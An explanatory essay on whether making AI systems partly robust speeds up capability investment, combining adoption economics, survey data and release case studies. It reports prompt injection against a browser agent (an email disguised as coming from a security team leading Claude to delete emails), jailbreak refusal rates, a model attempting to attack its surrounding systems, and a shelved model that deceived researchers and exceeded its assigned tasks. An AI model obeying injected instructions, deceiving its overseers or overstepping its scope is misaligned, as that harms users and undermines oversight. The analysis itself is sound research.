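# Does making an AI system partly robust speed up investment in AI capabilities?

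## The claim and the steps it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail in recurring ways. For example, a chatbot makes claims that have no basis, or an assistant that reads web pages obeys instructions that a stranger has hidden in one of them. Developers, universities and non-profit groups work on making such failures rarer, which most people would call safety work. Since the early 2020s, some researchers have worried that a system that fails less often is easier to sell, that the sales help pay for stronger systems, and that those systems may bring dangers that the original fix does nothing to reduce.

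In an invented example, an insurance broker with 2,000 employees tries out an AI assistant that drafts customer letters in a department of 40. About one draft in twenty cites a policy clause that does not exist, so somebody has to check every letter. The trial saves little time, and the firm stops at 40 licences. The developer then ships an update that cuts invented clauses to one draft in two hundred, and spot checks become enough. The firm buys licences for everyone, which raises the developer's income from this customer fiftyfold, and the developer spends some of the money on training its next model. The assistant still obeys instructions hidden in incoming emails, and 2,000 employees now use it instead of 40.

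Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, define a failure mode as a particular way in which a system might fail. Two failure modes of the broker's assistant are inventing clauses and obeying hidden instructions. Hendrycks and Mazeika also measure reliability in "nines", as engineers do. A system that succeeds with probability p has k nines, where k = −log₁₀(1 − p), so 90% success is one nine and 99.99% is four. Each added nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth of what it was. The assistant's success rate at avoiding invented clauses rose from 95% to 99.5%, or from 1.3 nines to 2.3, but its success rate at resisting hidden instructions did not improve.

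The update is a mitigation, a measure that makes a failure mode rarer or less harmful without removing it. It leaves the broker with a partly robust system, one that has fewer known failures but still has others, some of them undiscovered. AI products are normally in this condition. Hendrycks and Mazeika think no real-world system can be totally reliable, because of adversaries, rare situations and unforeseen behaviour. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR.AI, describes a program that the group trained to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far above human level. The training used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the program won 97% of its games. Defences help only partly. An image classifier with one of the best defences at the time had 74% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 43% after an attacker had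 slightly altered them.

The broker acted because of reassurance, meaning a fall in the risk that a decision-maker perceives. Perceived risk can be higher or lower than actual risk. The managers judged the assistant by its letters, which had improved, but hidden instructions do not show up in a sample of letters.

Capability investment means the money, computing power and staff that go into building more capable AI, as distinct from running existing models. A large part of it goes into scaling, which means using more computing power in training to get a stronger model. A developer that rents extra chips to serve the broker's 2,000 employees is spending more on AI, but it is not yet making a capability investment.

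### The chain

Between the repaired failure and the stronger model lie several steps, and each has a condition of its own.

1. A failure becomes rarer. The mitigation has to work where customers use the system, as well as in the developer's tests.
2. Someone feels reassured. This may be a customer, but it may also be an insurer, an investor or the developer's own staff who decide on releases.
3. Deployment widens. For that, the failure must have been the binding constraint, meaning the one obstacle whose removal changes the outcome. If the broker's lawyers would have vetoed the rollout on privacy grounds anyway, fewer invented clauses sell no licences.
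4. Revenue rises, or investors come to expect that it will. Free users and heavy discounts can widen deployment without doing much for income.
5. Capability investment rises. The developer or its backers must put part of the new money into stronger models, when they could also spend it on serving customers, cutting prices or paying down losses.
6. Stronger systems arrive sooner. The extra money has to buy time, which it may fail to do if chips, electricity or skilled staff are what is scarce.

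The steps multiply, so a small value at any one of them makes the whole effect small. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the firms still holding back could together add 40% to a developer's revenue. Firms with a quarter of that potential revenue are holding back because the AI system invents facts, and half of them, by revenue, notice the improvement and act on it within a year. Revenue then rises by 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 5%. If the developer divides the extra income as it divides the rest, capability investment also rises by 5%. Now suppose that invented facts were the real obstacle for only a fortieth of the potential revenue, because most of the hesitant firms were waiting for their lawyers. The increase falls to 0.5%, and neither a better mitigation nor more reinvestment by the developer would raise it much.

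This arithmetic is too simple in some respects. It follows a straight line from cause to outcome, which Hendrycks and Mazeika warn, in the context of accident analysis, leaves out feedback loops and multiple causes. Investors can act on expected revenue long before the broker signs a contract. Stronger systems bring new failure modes, which start the sequence again. Developers may respond to lower risk with bolder releases, which is known as risk compensation. The effect of mitigations may also be very uneven, because several in a row might produce no sales until the next one removes the binding constraint and opens a whole market. The average effect could therefore be small even if the effect is large in a few cases.

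### What would have happened anyway

If a developer fixes a failure and its spending on new models doubles over the next year, that alone is weak evidence that the fix caused the increase, since spending might have doubled anyway. The relevant measure is the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between actual investment and what investment would have been without the mitigation. Existing momentum is the growth in capability investment that would have occurred without the mitigation. In a fast-growing industry, this growth can hide a real effect or be mistaken for one.

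The effect on investment also depends on whether developers would have done the work themselves. If a university group publishes a method for reducing invented facts in March, and the developer would have found its own by September, the group has brought wider sales forward by six months but has not caused all the sales that follow. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored ten fields by how much they help to prevent catastrophes on the scale of human extinction, and gave robustness to changing conditions one point out of ten. He also scored how neglected each field was. Robustness got five out of ten for 2015 and three for 2020, and he expected one for 2030, because technology companies cannot roll out AI products without it and so have every incentive to work on it. Critch stressed that the scores are subjective,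 but his reasoning is hard to dismiss. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) applies similar reasoning to governments and foundations, whose spending on making AI more useful may replace work that companies would have done.

The mitigations most likely to raise revenue are the ones customers are pressing for, and developers would have produced those soon without outside help. This complicates the worry as a whole, because an outside researcher's work tends to have a small counterfactual effect when its commercial effect is strong. The exceptions would be mitigations that matter a great deal to buyers but that developers could not easily have found themselves.

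How firms decide to deploy also affects how much the public gains from the research. If the broker deploys any assistant that makes fewer than one error in a hundred letters, research on invented clauses mainly brings the rollout forward, and the assistant is about as reliable as it would have been at the later date. If the broker weighs reliability against speed and price, the deployed assistant keeps some of the improvement in reliability. Critch's low score fits better if firms use fixed thresholds than if they make these trade-offs.

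### A second path, through the technology itself

Safety work can also speed up AI without involving customers, because the method itself may make a model more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this a capabilities externality. They imagine a researcher who wants to improve model A on some safety measure. Model B does better on that measure without being more capable in general, while model C does better partly because it is more capable in general. Their examples of methods that improve both safety and capabilities include pretraining, the long first phase of learning from a large body of data, which makes models more accurate and more robust.

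There are several ways to make the office assistant invent fewer clauses. The model could become more accurate about insurance, which is a gain in capability. It could become better at detecting when its answers are unreliable, which Hendrycks and Mazeika would count as calibration, a safety goal. Or the developer could leave the model alone and add a program that looks up every clause before a letter goes out. The broker would get much the same product each way, but the options are quite different on the technical path, since the lookup program doesn't improve the model itself.

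Researchers can test for the technical path by measuring both safety and general capability. In *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of posts, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside did this for anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image classifiers tended to be better at it. But on that trend, even a perfectly accurate classifier would have scored only about 88% on the detection measure, so reaching the top scores required methods aimed at detection itself. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) later examined AI safety benchmarks in general in *Safetywashing* and found that their relation to general capabilities was poorly understood.

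Making a model more resistant to deliberate attack can reduce its general capability. FAR.AI gave the example of the leading defence for image classifiers in 2022, which reached 84% accuracy on ordinary pictures, a level undefended models had reached four years earlier. The group called this loss a "robustness tax". Such a method may still speed up the industry commercially, if buyers care more about attacks than about the lost accuracy. So benchmark scores can show that a method leaves general capability unchanged, but they don't measure how many firms will buy the result.

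### Early statements of the worry

Most early writing on the subject discusses the technical path at length and the economic one in a few lines. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the objection that safety work will create a false perception of safety and lead companies to release models earlier. They reply that many companies plainly lacked credible safety efforts at the time, that some had no safety research team, and that the field should guard against false security in future, as other industries do. This is a reasonable answer about mistaken confidence, but it leaves out the case in which the confidence is justified because the system has become safer, and the system sells better as a result.

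Hendrycks and Woodside discuss that case in the fourth post of *Pragmatic AI Safety*. They grant that safety has commercial value, since companies are more likely to deploy systems that people regard as safe, and that this could bring forward existential risks (human extinction or something comparably final) even if the safety work adds nothing to capability. But they judge this "a very small effect compared with the effect of directly working on capabilities". They add that the same worry would apply to talking about the dangers of AI, which draws attention to the technology and might attract investment, yet nobody should conclude that the dangers must stay secret.

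The second argument rebuts anyone who would abandon safety research because of the side effect, but it has no bearing on how large the side effect is. Hendrycks and Woodside judge the size without calculating it, and their comparison is lenient, because almost anything looks small beside the work of people trying to build stronger models. A funder choosing between two safety projects would want to compare the acceleration each causes with the safety it adds. Hendrycks and Woodside were also writing in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT and the rush of investment that followed it, an episode people still disagree about.

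By the end of 2023 the worry had a name and a more detailed mechanism. Guest and colleagues call it the relative progress problem. In their view society should want safeguards to advance quickly relative to dangerous capabilities, and some alignment work (work on getting AI systems to act as their developers intend) could worsen that ratio. They describe four ways in which this might happen:

- Existing systems become more useful, which brings in money for the next generation and also gives developers better tools for AI research.
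- Alignment research turns up insights that help to build stronger models.
- Researchers obtain money meant for alignment and spend it on capabilities.
- Talk of powerful, dangerous AI makes more people want to build it.

The economic path covers only the money from more useful systems. Guest and colleagues argue that alignment work makes a system more useful because the same techniques often reduce risk and improve the product, and because a developer that sees less risk will feel comfortable deploying the system more widely. Their example is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained partly on people's ratings of its answers. This training made the model more useful and presumably made users more willing to pay for it. Higher profits left more money for later training runs or made it easier to raise capital. Rivals may also react. After ChatGPT appeared, Alphabet reportedly declared a "code red" and turned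 much more of its attention to AI products.

They say the harm arises only if the mechanisms have a large enough effect, and they do not estimate that effect. They suggest that incidental research insights may matter little because so many people already work on capabilities directly, but they do not say the same about increased investment. They also think a mitigation that speeds up spending is still worth having if it advances safeguards by more, so someone could accept every step of the argument and still support the work.

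Earlier that year, FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* addressed in one paragraph whether improving robustness would also improve capabilities. FAR.AI believed the research it recommended would have limited side effects on capabilities, but conceded that making a model more capable in general may be one of the easiest ways to make it more robust. It therefore advised researchers to aim to narrow the gap between a system's average and worst-case performance, since raising worst-case performance alone might just mean building a stronger model. This advice concerns only the technical path, so a lab could follow it and still sell far more licences.

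Elsewhere in the same document, FAR.AI describes the opposite order, in which revenue comes first and pays for robustness. Few people in 2023 were losing large sums to attacks on AI systems, and the group expected the incentive to fix the weaknesses to grow as companies deployed profitable but vulnerable products. Spending and reliability would then rise together, just as they would if reliability were driving the spending.

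## How failure rates decide whether customers adopt an AI system

The insurance broker stopped at 40 licences because checking the letters used up most of the time that the assistant saved. Another firm with the same assistant might have bought far more licences, or none, depending on what a mistake would cost it. Let v be the money a firm saves each time an AI system does a task, p the probability that the system fails at the task, and L the loss from a failure that nobody catches. A firm that uses the system without checking its work gains v − pL per task on average, so it profits when p is below v/L.

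If each task saves $10 (v) and each failure costs $500 (L), the system is worth using only if the failure rate p is below 2%. At 1%, the firm loses $5 per task to failures and keeps the other $5. At 4%, it loses $20 per task to failures and would do better without the system. The break-even rate depends only on the ratio of v to L. With the same $10 saving, a firm that drafts internal notes, where a mistake costs perhaps $20, can tolerate any rate under 50%, while a firm whose mistakes cost $50,000 needs fewer than one failure in 5,000 tasks.

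The rule assumes that the firm cares only about averages. A small firm that a single lawsuit could bankrupt would insist on a failure rate below v/L. The firm also has to rely on its own estimate of the failure rate, so reassurance can affect its decision. It needs about 150 tasks in a row without a failure before it can be 95% confident that the rate is under 2%. Even then, the test covers only failures that turn up in ordinary use, not those caused by hidden instructions.

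### Tasks with many steps

Developers increasingly sell agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, such as opening files, filling in forms and sending messages. If each step fails independently with probability q, and one failed step makes the whole task fail, then a task of s steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)^s.

With 20 steps and a failure rate of 1% per step, 18.2% of tasks fail. Halving the rate per step to 0.5% is a real technical achievement, but 9.5% of tasks still fail, so a firm with a 2% threshold still doesn't buy the system. A tenfold cut, to 0.1% per step, lowers the rate per task to 1.98%, just below the threshold. The firm then gains nine cents per task, but it would lose money if the task had 21 steps.

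### Paying somebody to check

Most firms can pay someone to review the system's work instead of trusting it blindly or doing without it. If a review costs $4 per task and catches every failure, and the reviewer can fix mistakes at no extra cost, the firm earns $6 per task however often the system fails. Even the agent that fails on 18.2% of its tasks was therefore worth using before anyone improved it.

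The firm drops the check once failures would cost it less than the reviewer does, which happens when 500p < 4, or p < 0.8%. The tenfold cut is not enough, because for a 20-step task the failure rate per step would have to fall 25-fold from its starting value, to about 0.04%. The firm would then save the reviewer's wages, but it was already using the system for these tasks. The developer could raise its price by part of the $4 saved, so its revenue may still grow a little.

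Fewer failures open up new uses only where checking the AI's work costs more than the task saves, which was nearly the case for the broker. Checking is also useless if it comes too late, such as after an agent has already sent the money.

Real reviewers miss things. The table adds a reviewer who also costs $4 but overlooks one failure in ten.

| Failure rate per step | Failure rate per 20-step task | Gain per task, no check | Gain, check catches everything | Gain, check misses one failure in ten |
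|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.2% | −$81.05 | $6.00 | −$3.10 |
| 0.5% | 9.5% | −$37.70 | $6.00 | $1.23 |
| 0.1% | 1.98% | $0.09 | $6.00 | $5.01 |
| 0.03% | 0.6% | $7.01 | $6.00 | $5.70 |

For the firm with the fallible reviewer, halving the failure rate turns a loss of $3.10 per task into a gain of $1.23. So a modest mitigation can make deployment worthwhile after all, provided the customer has a good but imperfect check, as many offices probably do.

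How failures are spread over tasks also matters. Suppose an agent never fails at ordinary tasks, but in one task out of twenty something unusual makes each step fail 20% of the time. Its average failure rate is still 1% per step, but it spoils only 4.9% of its tasks because the failures are concentrated in the unusual ones. If the developer teaches the agent to flag the unusual tasks, the firm can send only those to the reviewer. Checking then costs an average of 20 cents per task, and the firm gains $9.80. Better calibration can therefore attract customers as well as fewer mistakes can. The agent is no more accurate than before, but the customer who refused to use it unchecked now has good reason to use it everywhere.

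### Mitigations that cost the customer something

The calculation so far assumes that lowering the failure rate has no downside. Protecting a system against deliberate attack often does have one, as FAR.AI's "robustness tax" on image classifiers showed. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, worked out when a firm should accept this tradeoff. In their model, an ordinary system is right with probability A on normal inputs and always wrong on attacks. A robust system is never fooled by the attack itself, but its accuracy on all inputs, including attacks, is only A − z. If attacks make up a fraction p of inputs, and a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the firm breaks even when z = Ap. For example, if the ordinary system is 95% accurate on normal inputs and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust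 system must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth adopting.

That leaves room for a loss of accuracy of less than one percentage point. Raff and colleagues also estimate that robust training can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, and they advise most companies against it. They make an exception where attacks cost much more than ordinary errors. A bank, for example, can often recover a loan it approved by mistake, but not one that a fraudster has moved abroad. By their formula, the acceptable loss of accuracy rises to 8.7 points if an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error.

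Their examples are mostly systems that classify things, such as fraud and malware detectors, so the figures don't carry over to office assistants. Their other argument, that firms can often deal with attacks by changing the system around the model, does carry over. The broker could require a person to approve anything its assistant sends outside the firm. It would then have little reason to pay extra for a model that a research group had made more resistant to hidden instructions.

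### From one customer to a market

Customers differ in their savings, losses and checking costs, so their thresholds differ. A customer uses a system if its failure rate p is below the customer's threshold, and the adoption curve plots the share of customers who do so against p. A mitigation that lowers the failure rate adds the customers whose thresholds lie between the new rate and the old one.

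In a hypothetical market of 1,000 firms, 300 accept a failure rate of up to 20%, 100 accept up to 5%, 500 accept up to 1%, and 100 accept no more than 0.01%. At a failure rate of 10%, 300 firms use the system. Cutting the rate to 4% adds 100 firms, cutting it to 2% adds none, and cutting it to 0.9% adds 500. The developer could then reduce failures ninefold, to 0.1%, without gaining a customer. An economist who observed only one of these cuts could therefore misjudge how much reliability affects demand, finding no effect between 4% and 2% or a very large one between 2% and 0.9%.

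Thresholds in a real market are more spread out, so most improvements probably bring in some new customers. The curve also applies within a single firm, because each task has its own threshold. The broker might let the assistant write routine letters at one failure rate but settle small claims only at a much lower one. A developer's income can therefore grow without new customers, as existing ones use the system for more tasks.

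### Tsoy's model

In Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reliability has no thresholds to cross. Tsoy models one company that provides an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Before they had the AI model, each firm's cost per unit of output was a fixed amount. With the AI model the cost becomes

a + b/n^β

where n is the amount of data that has gone into safety training. The constant a is what a unit would cost with a perfectly trained model, including the accidents that even this model would cause. The second term is the extra cost of accidents due to imperfect training, for instance when a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancellation. The number b sets how large this cost is and β how quickly more data reduces it.

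More safety training lowers the firms' costs, so they sell more and, because their use of the AI model grows in line with their output, they also use the model more. But the returns diminish. If β were one half, halving the accident term would take four times as much data, and cutting it to a tenth would take a hundred times as much. To sell to the customer with the 20-step task, a developer would first have to pay for all the extra data needed.

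In Tsoy's model, by contrast, every improvement raises use slightly, by an amount that depends on the size of the accident term, which Tsoy assumes to be small. Suppose that the cost of making a unit with a perfectly trained AI model, including the cost of running the model, is half the highest price any consumer would pay, and that imperfect training adds an accident term equal to 2% of that price. Halving the accident term then raises output, and with it the use of the AI model, by about 2% if the provider charges a flat subscription. If the provider charges by the amount of text processed, it can take part of the saving through a higher fee, and use rises by less.

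Tsoy also lets the firms do their own safety training, which matters for the counterfactual effect. Each firm has a target for total training and makes up whatever the provider's work doesn't cover. If a firm wants the equivalent of 1,000 training examples and the provider's work is worth 300, the firm collects 700. If the provider's contribution rises to 600, the firm collects 400 and its accident rate doesn't change. Accidents become rarer only when the provider's contribution exceeds 1,000. So an outside group that gave the provider a better method might save the firms some money for a while without making their products safer or more widely used.

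The provider may invest less in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because it bargains with each firm over the fee and so collects only part of what its safety work is worth to them. Competition, by contrast, pushes the firms towards more safety training than would maximise that profit.

Tsoy derives these results algebraically and does not test them on data. The economic model covers minor errors that further training makes rarer, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and leaves out catastrophes. It also assumes that all firms are alike and that each already profits from using the AI model. It can therefore show how much more existing customers would use a safer AI model, but not how many new customers would sign up.

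### Why firms say they do without AI

Surveys are the best available guide to how many customers are waiting. The U.S. Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of businesses reported using it, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). That winter the bureau added a longer set of questions, which about 117,000 businesses answered. The response rate was around 10%, according to Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

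The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) asks firms why they do "not plan to use Artificial Intelligence (AI) during the next six months". Firms can select any number of reasons, from cost and lack of skilled staff to concerns about privacy and security. The list doesn't include AI making mistakes, and the closest options are "AI is not a mature enough technology yet" and "Previous or current use of AI did not meet expectations".

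The Independent Tribune reported that in North Carolina, where AI use is close to the national level, about 63% of firms without plans to use AI said it did not apply to their business. Lack of knowledge about AI and worries about privacy or security came next, at roughly 22% each, compared with 7% for cost and 6% for skills. Some of the 63% may have meant that AI isn't good enough for their kind of work, but the answer is probably accurate for a roofing company.

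European firms give different answers, largely because Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asks a different group. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) reports that national offices surveyed 148,000 of the 1.5 million enterprises covered in 2021. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council that advises the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, gives Eurostat's 2025 results for firms with at least ten workers that had considered AI but were not using it. Missing expertise was by far the most common reason, and only 17.8% thought AI would not be useful.

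*Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) breaks the same survey down by firm size. Its percentages are much lower, apparently because they refer to all firms of a given size, including those that already use AI. A dash in the table means the source gives no share for that answer.

| Reason for not using AI | EU firms that had considered AI | All EU firms with 250 or more workers | North Carolina firms with no plans to use AI |
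|---|---|---|---|
| Missing expertise or skills | 70.3% | 10.3% | 6% |
| Lack of knowledge about AI | – | – | 22% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 53.6% | 8.1% | – |
| Privacy (in the US, also security) | 52.7% | 9.3% | 22% |
| Cost | – | 5.5% | 7% |
| Not useful or not applicable | 17.8% | 1.6% | 63% |

Markeviciute lists eight reasons, and inaccuracy is not among them either. Firms' concerns about unreliability may be counted under several of the listed reasons. A firm that fears being sued over a wrong answer may have ticked unclear legal consequences, and one that could not judge the answers may have ticked missing expertise.

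The European figures give a rough upper limit on how many more firms would adopt AI if it failed less often. In 2025 about 20% of the firms in Eurostat's survey used AI, and another 11.1% had considered it but did not use it. The remaining 69% or so had apparently never considered it, so a lower error rate is unlikely to make them adopt it. Of the firms that had considered AI, 70.3% said they lacked expertise. If that was a real obstacle, a mitigation alone would not bring them in, which leaves at most 29.7% of the group, or 3.3% of all firms. If all of them adopted AI, the number of firms using it would rise by about a sixth. Most of them presumably had other reasons for not using it as well, so the true increase should be well below that.

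The ceiling has two weaknesses. Large firms spend much more than small ones, so a sixth more customers could raise revenue by much more or much less than a sixth. It also leaves out firms that already use AI and might use more of it, like the broker with its 40 licences. In a Bank of Canada (2026) survey with 314 responses, about 70% of the business leaders used AI in a typical working week, but more than half of the firms either used it rarely or didn't use it and had no plans to within a year. This gap is consistent with the work of checking output limiting adoption, since a manager who asks a chatbot for a summary reads the result anyway. It is equally consistent with chatbots simply being easier to try than to build into a production process.

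The surveys also don't measure how strongly a concern deters a buyer. A firm that names privacy might accept the product at a 10% discount or refuse it even for free. To tell these apart, researchers would have to offer buyers the same assistant at several error rates and several prices, and record what they choose. Without that data, the surveys can't show how much adoption changes with the error rate, which is the most important input to an estimate of lost revenue.

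### Where unreliability seems to hold firms back

Among firms that already use AI, there is stronger evidence that failures matter, especially for agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026. Nearly nine in ten worked for organisations that regularly use AI in at least one part of the business. Some 47% said their organisations were scaling chatbots, meaning they had gone beyond trials to wide use, but only about 20% said the same of agents. The adoption rule predicts such a gap, because a person reads a chatbot's output before anything happens, while an agent takes many steps and acts on the result.

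McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. Nearly two-thirds named security and risk concerns as the top barrier to fully scaling agents, well ahead of regulatory uncertainty and technical limitations. When asked which risks were highly relevant to them, 74% named inaccuracy and 72% named cybersecurity. But the respondents all worked on AI governance, risk or investment decisions, and someone whose job is managing risk is likely to put risk first. "Security and risk" also covers everything from invented facts to stolen data, so a developer could not tell from that answer which mitigation would sell.

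Many firms also tolerate failures. According to CX Today's *McKinsey's State Of AI*, 51% of respondents to the larger survey's 2025 edition reported at least one bad consequence of using AI, most commonly inaccuracy (30%). A year later, the share of AI-using organisations that were scaling the technology had risen from 38% to 44%, and 60% of respondents expected to spend more on it. Tinkoff and colleagues also looked at the 6% of respondents who credit AI with significant value and at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit. These organisations were more likely than others to have decided when a person must check the output. They seem to have got their results with a checking system in place, rather than waiting until they no longer needed one.

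The share of large organisations scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. Better models are probably not the main cause, since smaller organisations can buy the same models. Large organisations may be better able to afford reviewers and technical controls, or have more tasks worth automating. Developers also affect adoption by releasing some agents in stages. Cost is a further limit, which fewer failures would do little to remove. One in five respondents said their organisation was restricting its use of AI because of what it costs to run.

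## When developers, insurers and regulators allow wider deployment

Developers release some AI systems to only a few users at first, which limits who can buy them. A release condition is a requirement, set by a developer, insurer or regulator, that a system must meet before more people can use it. It might be a low failure rate in a test, a particular safeguard or an auditor's approval. Like a customer's threshold, a release condition can make a small improvement matter more than a large one. If a developer will open a product to everyone once fewer than 2% of test attacks succeed, a cut from 11% to 3% isn't enough to widen the release, but a further cut to 1.9% is.

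Most products have to meet several conditions before release, and the release date depends on the last one met. If the safeguards will be ready in week 12 and the features in week 10, research that delivers the safeguards five weeks sooner brings the release forward by only two weeks. If the features won't be ready until week 14, the research doesn't change the release date. The developer would still have improved the safeguards before releasing the product, so the order of events is weak evidence that one caused the other.

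### Anthropic's browser agent

In August 2025 Anthropic gave 1,000 subscribers to its premium Max plan a Chrome extension that lets its AI model, Claude, read web pages, click links and fill in forms. The main danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the model reads. In one test, Claude read an email disguised as a message from the security team and followed its instructions to delete emails.

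Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* reports results for 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without mitigations and 11.2% with them. In these tests, Claude acted on its own, whereas by default it asked users before risky steps such as purchases. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, the mitigations cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

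Before making the extension more widely available, Anthropic wanted to consider a broader range of attacks and get their success rates "much closer to zero", but it didn't name a figure. The software developer Simon Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and found it hard to imagine that releasing such a product could be a good idea without complete protection.

The table shows when Anthropic widened access to Claude in Chrome and the reasons it gave at each step. The dates come from the company's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*.

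| Date | Who had access | What Anthropic reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max users | Attack success of 11.2% with mitigations |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max users | New features, such as longer workflows |
| 29 September 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waitlist | A new default model and more features |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Attack success of 1.4% to 2.4% on a new test |
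| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans, as a beta | Months of testing, a coding feature, controls for administrators |
| 2026 | All paid plans, as a finished product | Attack success of 0% to 0.3% with the newest models, on a harder test |

The user group grew tenfold in the first three weeks. Anthropic attributed that growth to new features and did not report a new attack rate. Public evidence shows that mitigations accompanied the September expansions, but not that they caused them.

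The case for November is much stronger. Anthropic wrote that its improvements against prompt injection had "informed our decision to expand". It had tested the extension with a program that combines known attack techniques and gets 100 attempts in each environment. With Sonnet 4, the oldest model tested, better safeguards around the model cut the attacks' success rate from 10.7% to 2.0%. Switching to the newer Opus 4.5 with the old safeguards cut it only to 7.6%, and both changes together cut it to 1.4%. Anthropic had named a condition in advance, made large progress on it and then cited that progress when it widened access. Without the improvement it would probably have waited, though nobody outside the company can tell for how long. It regarded browser-using AI as inevitable, and other developers were already releasing such agents.

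Wider access can also cancel the gain in safety. If each user faces as many attacks as before, cutting the attack success rate from 10.7% to 1.4% reduces successful attacks per user by a factor of about 7.6. If the number of users grows by more than that factor, there will be more successful attacks in total than before.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* again credits the defences for the decision to release. It also reports a newer test that uses stronger attacks from professional testers. With the best safeguards of November 2025, 16.7% of the attacks that reached Opus 4.5 succeeded, hardly better than the 17.6% without any safeguards. Both this figure and the earlier 1.4% are accurate, because they measure resistance to different attacks, and attackers in late 2025 may not have known the stronger ones. But a customer who took 1.4% as the chance that an attack would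 work trusted the safeguards too much. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, which introduced a new version of the tool in August 2026, still says that the company's measures reduce the risk but cannot eliminate it.

Each time Anthropic expanded access to the extension, it went to people who already paid for Claude. This matters for investment because the extra income had to come from upgrades, from new subscribers attracted by the feature, or from customers who would otherwise have left. On Anthropic's Enterprise plans, the extension is off by default, and a firm's administrators decide whether to turn it on and for which websites.

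### OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic stated its condition in one sentence of a product announcement. OpenAI had more formal rules for GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship model. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets out which safeguards a model needs once it has certain dangerous capabilities. The highest level of cybersecurity capability is Critical. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

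On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at this level. It paused any internal work with the model if that work did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. Eleven days later, a significant number of training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to move to more secure environments, with safety work first in the queue.

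OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, compared with 59% for the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave the models very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

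OpenAI began the release two days later. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that selected organisations got access first and that paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. OpenAI kept the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. On 9 September it added a caution to its safety report on the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Most customers who were going to read the test results and be reassured by them had probably done so by then.

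Whether the safeguards caused the release depends on which alternative it is compared with. Suppose, using invented dates, that OpenAI would have released Astra on 15 August with no rules, and in December with the rules but no new safeguards. The actual release on 3 September was then 19 days later than with no rules, but about three months earlier than with the rules alone. OpenAI did say that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections. Rules and safeguards together slowed Astra down, but an outside researcher who had supplied one of the safeguards would still have sped it up, because the rules were in place whatever the researcher did.

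OpenAI also made the condition easier to meet by withholding the most dangerous functions. It gave up some sales to security specialists, at least for a time, but could sell the rest of the product to everyone else. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt those customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

Once a developer has built such safeguards, it can reuse them. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra to ChatGPT subscribers and outside developers in October, with the protections built for Astra. Terra is also rated Critical, so the earlier work may have allowed OpenAI to release a second product at little extra cost. An estimate based only on the first release would miss this benefit. The safeguards' effect on Terra's sales would be hard to measure,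 though, because Terra's price was also half its predecessor's.

### A shelved model and two pauses

Safeguards that are good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It dropped the plan because the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at staying within its authorised scope and at telling users what work it had done.

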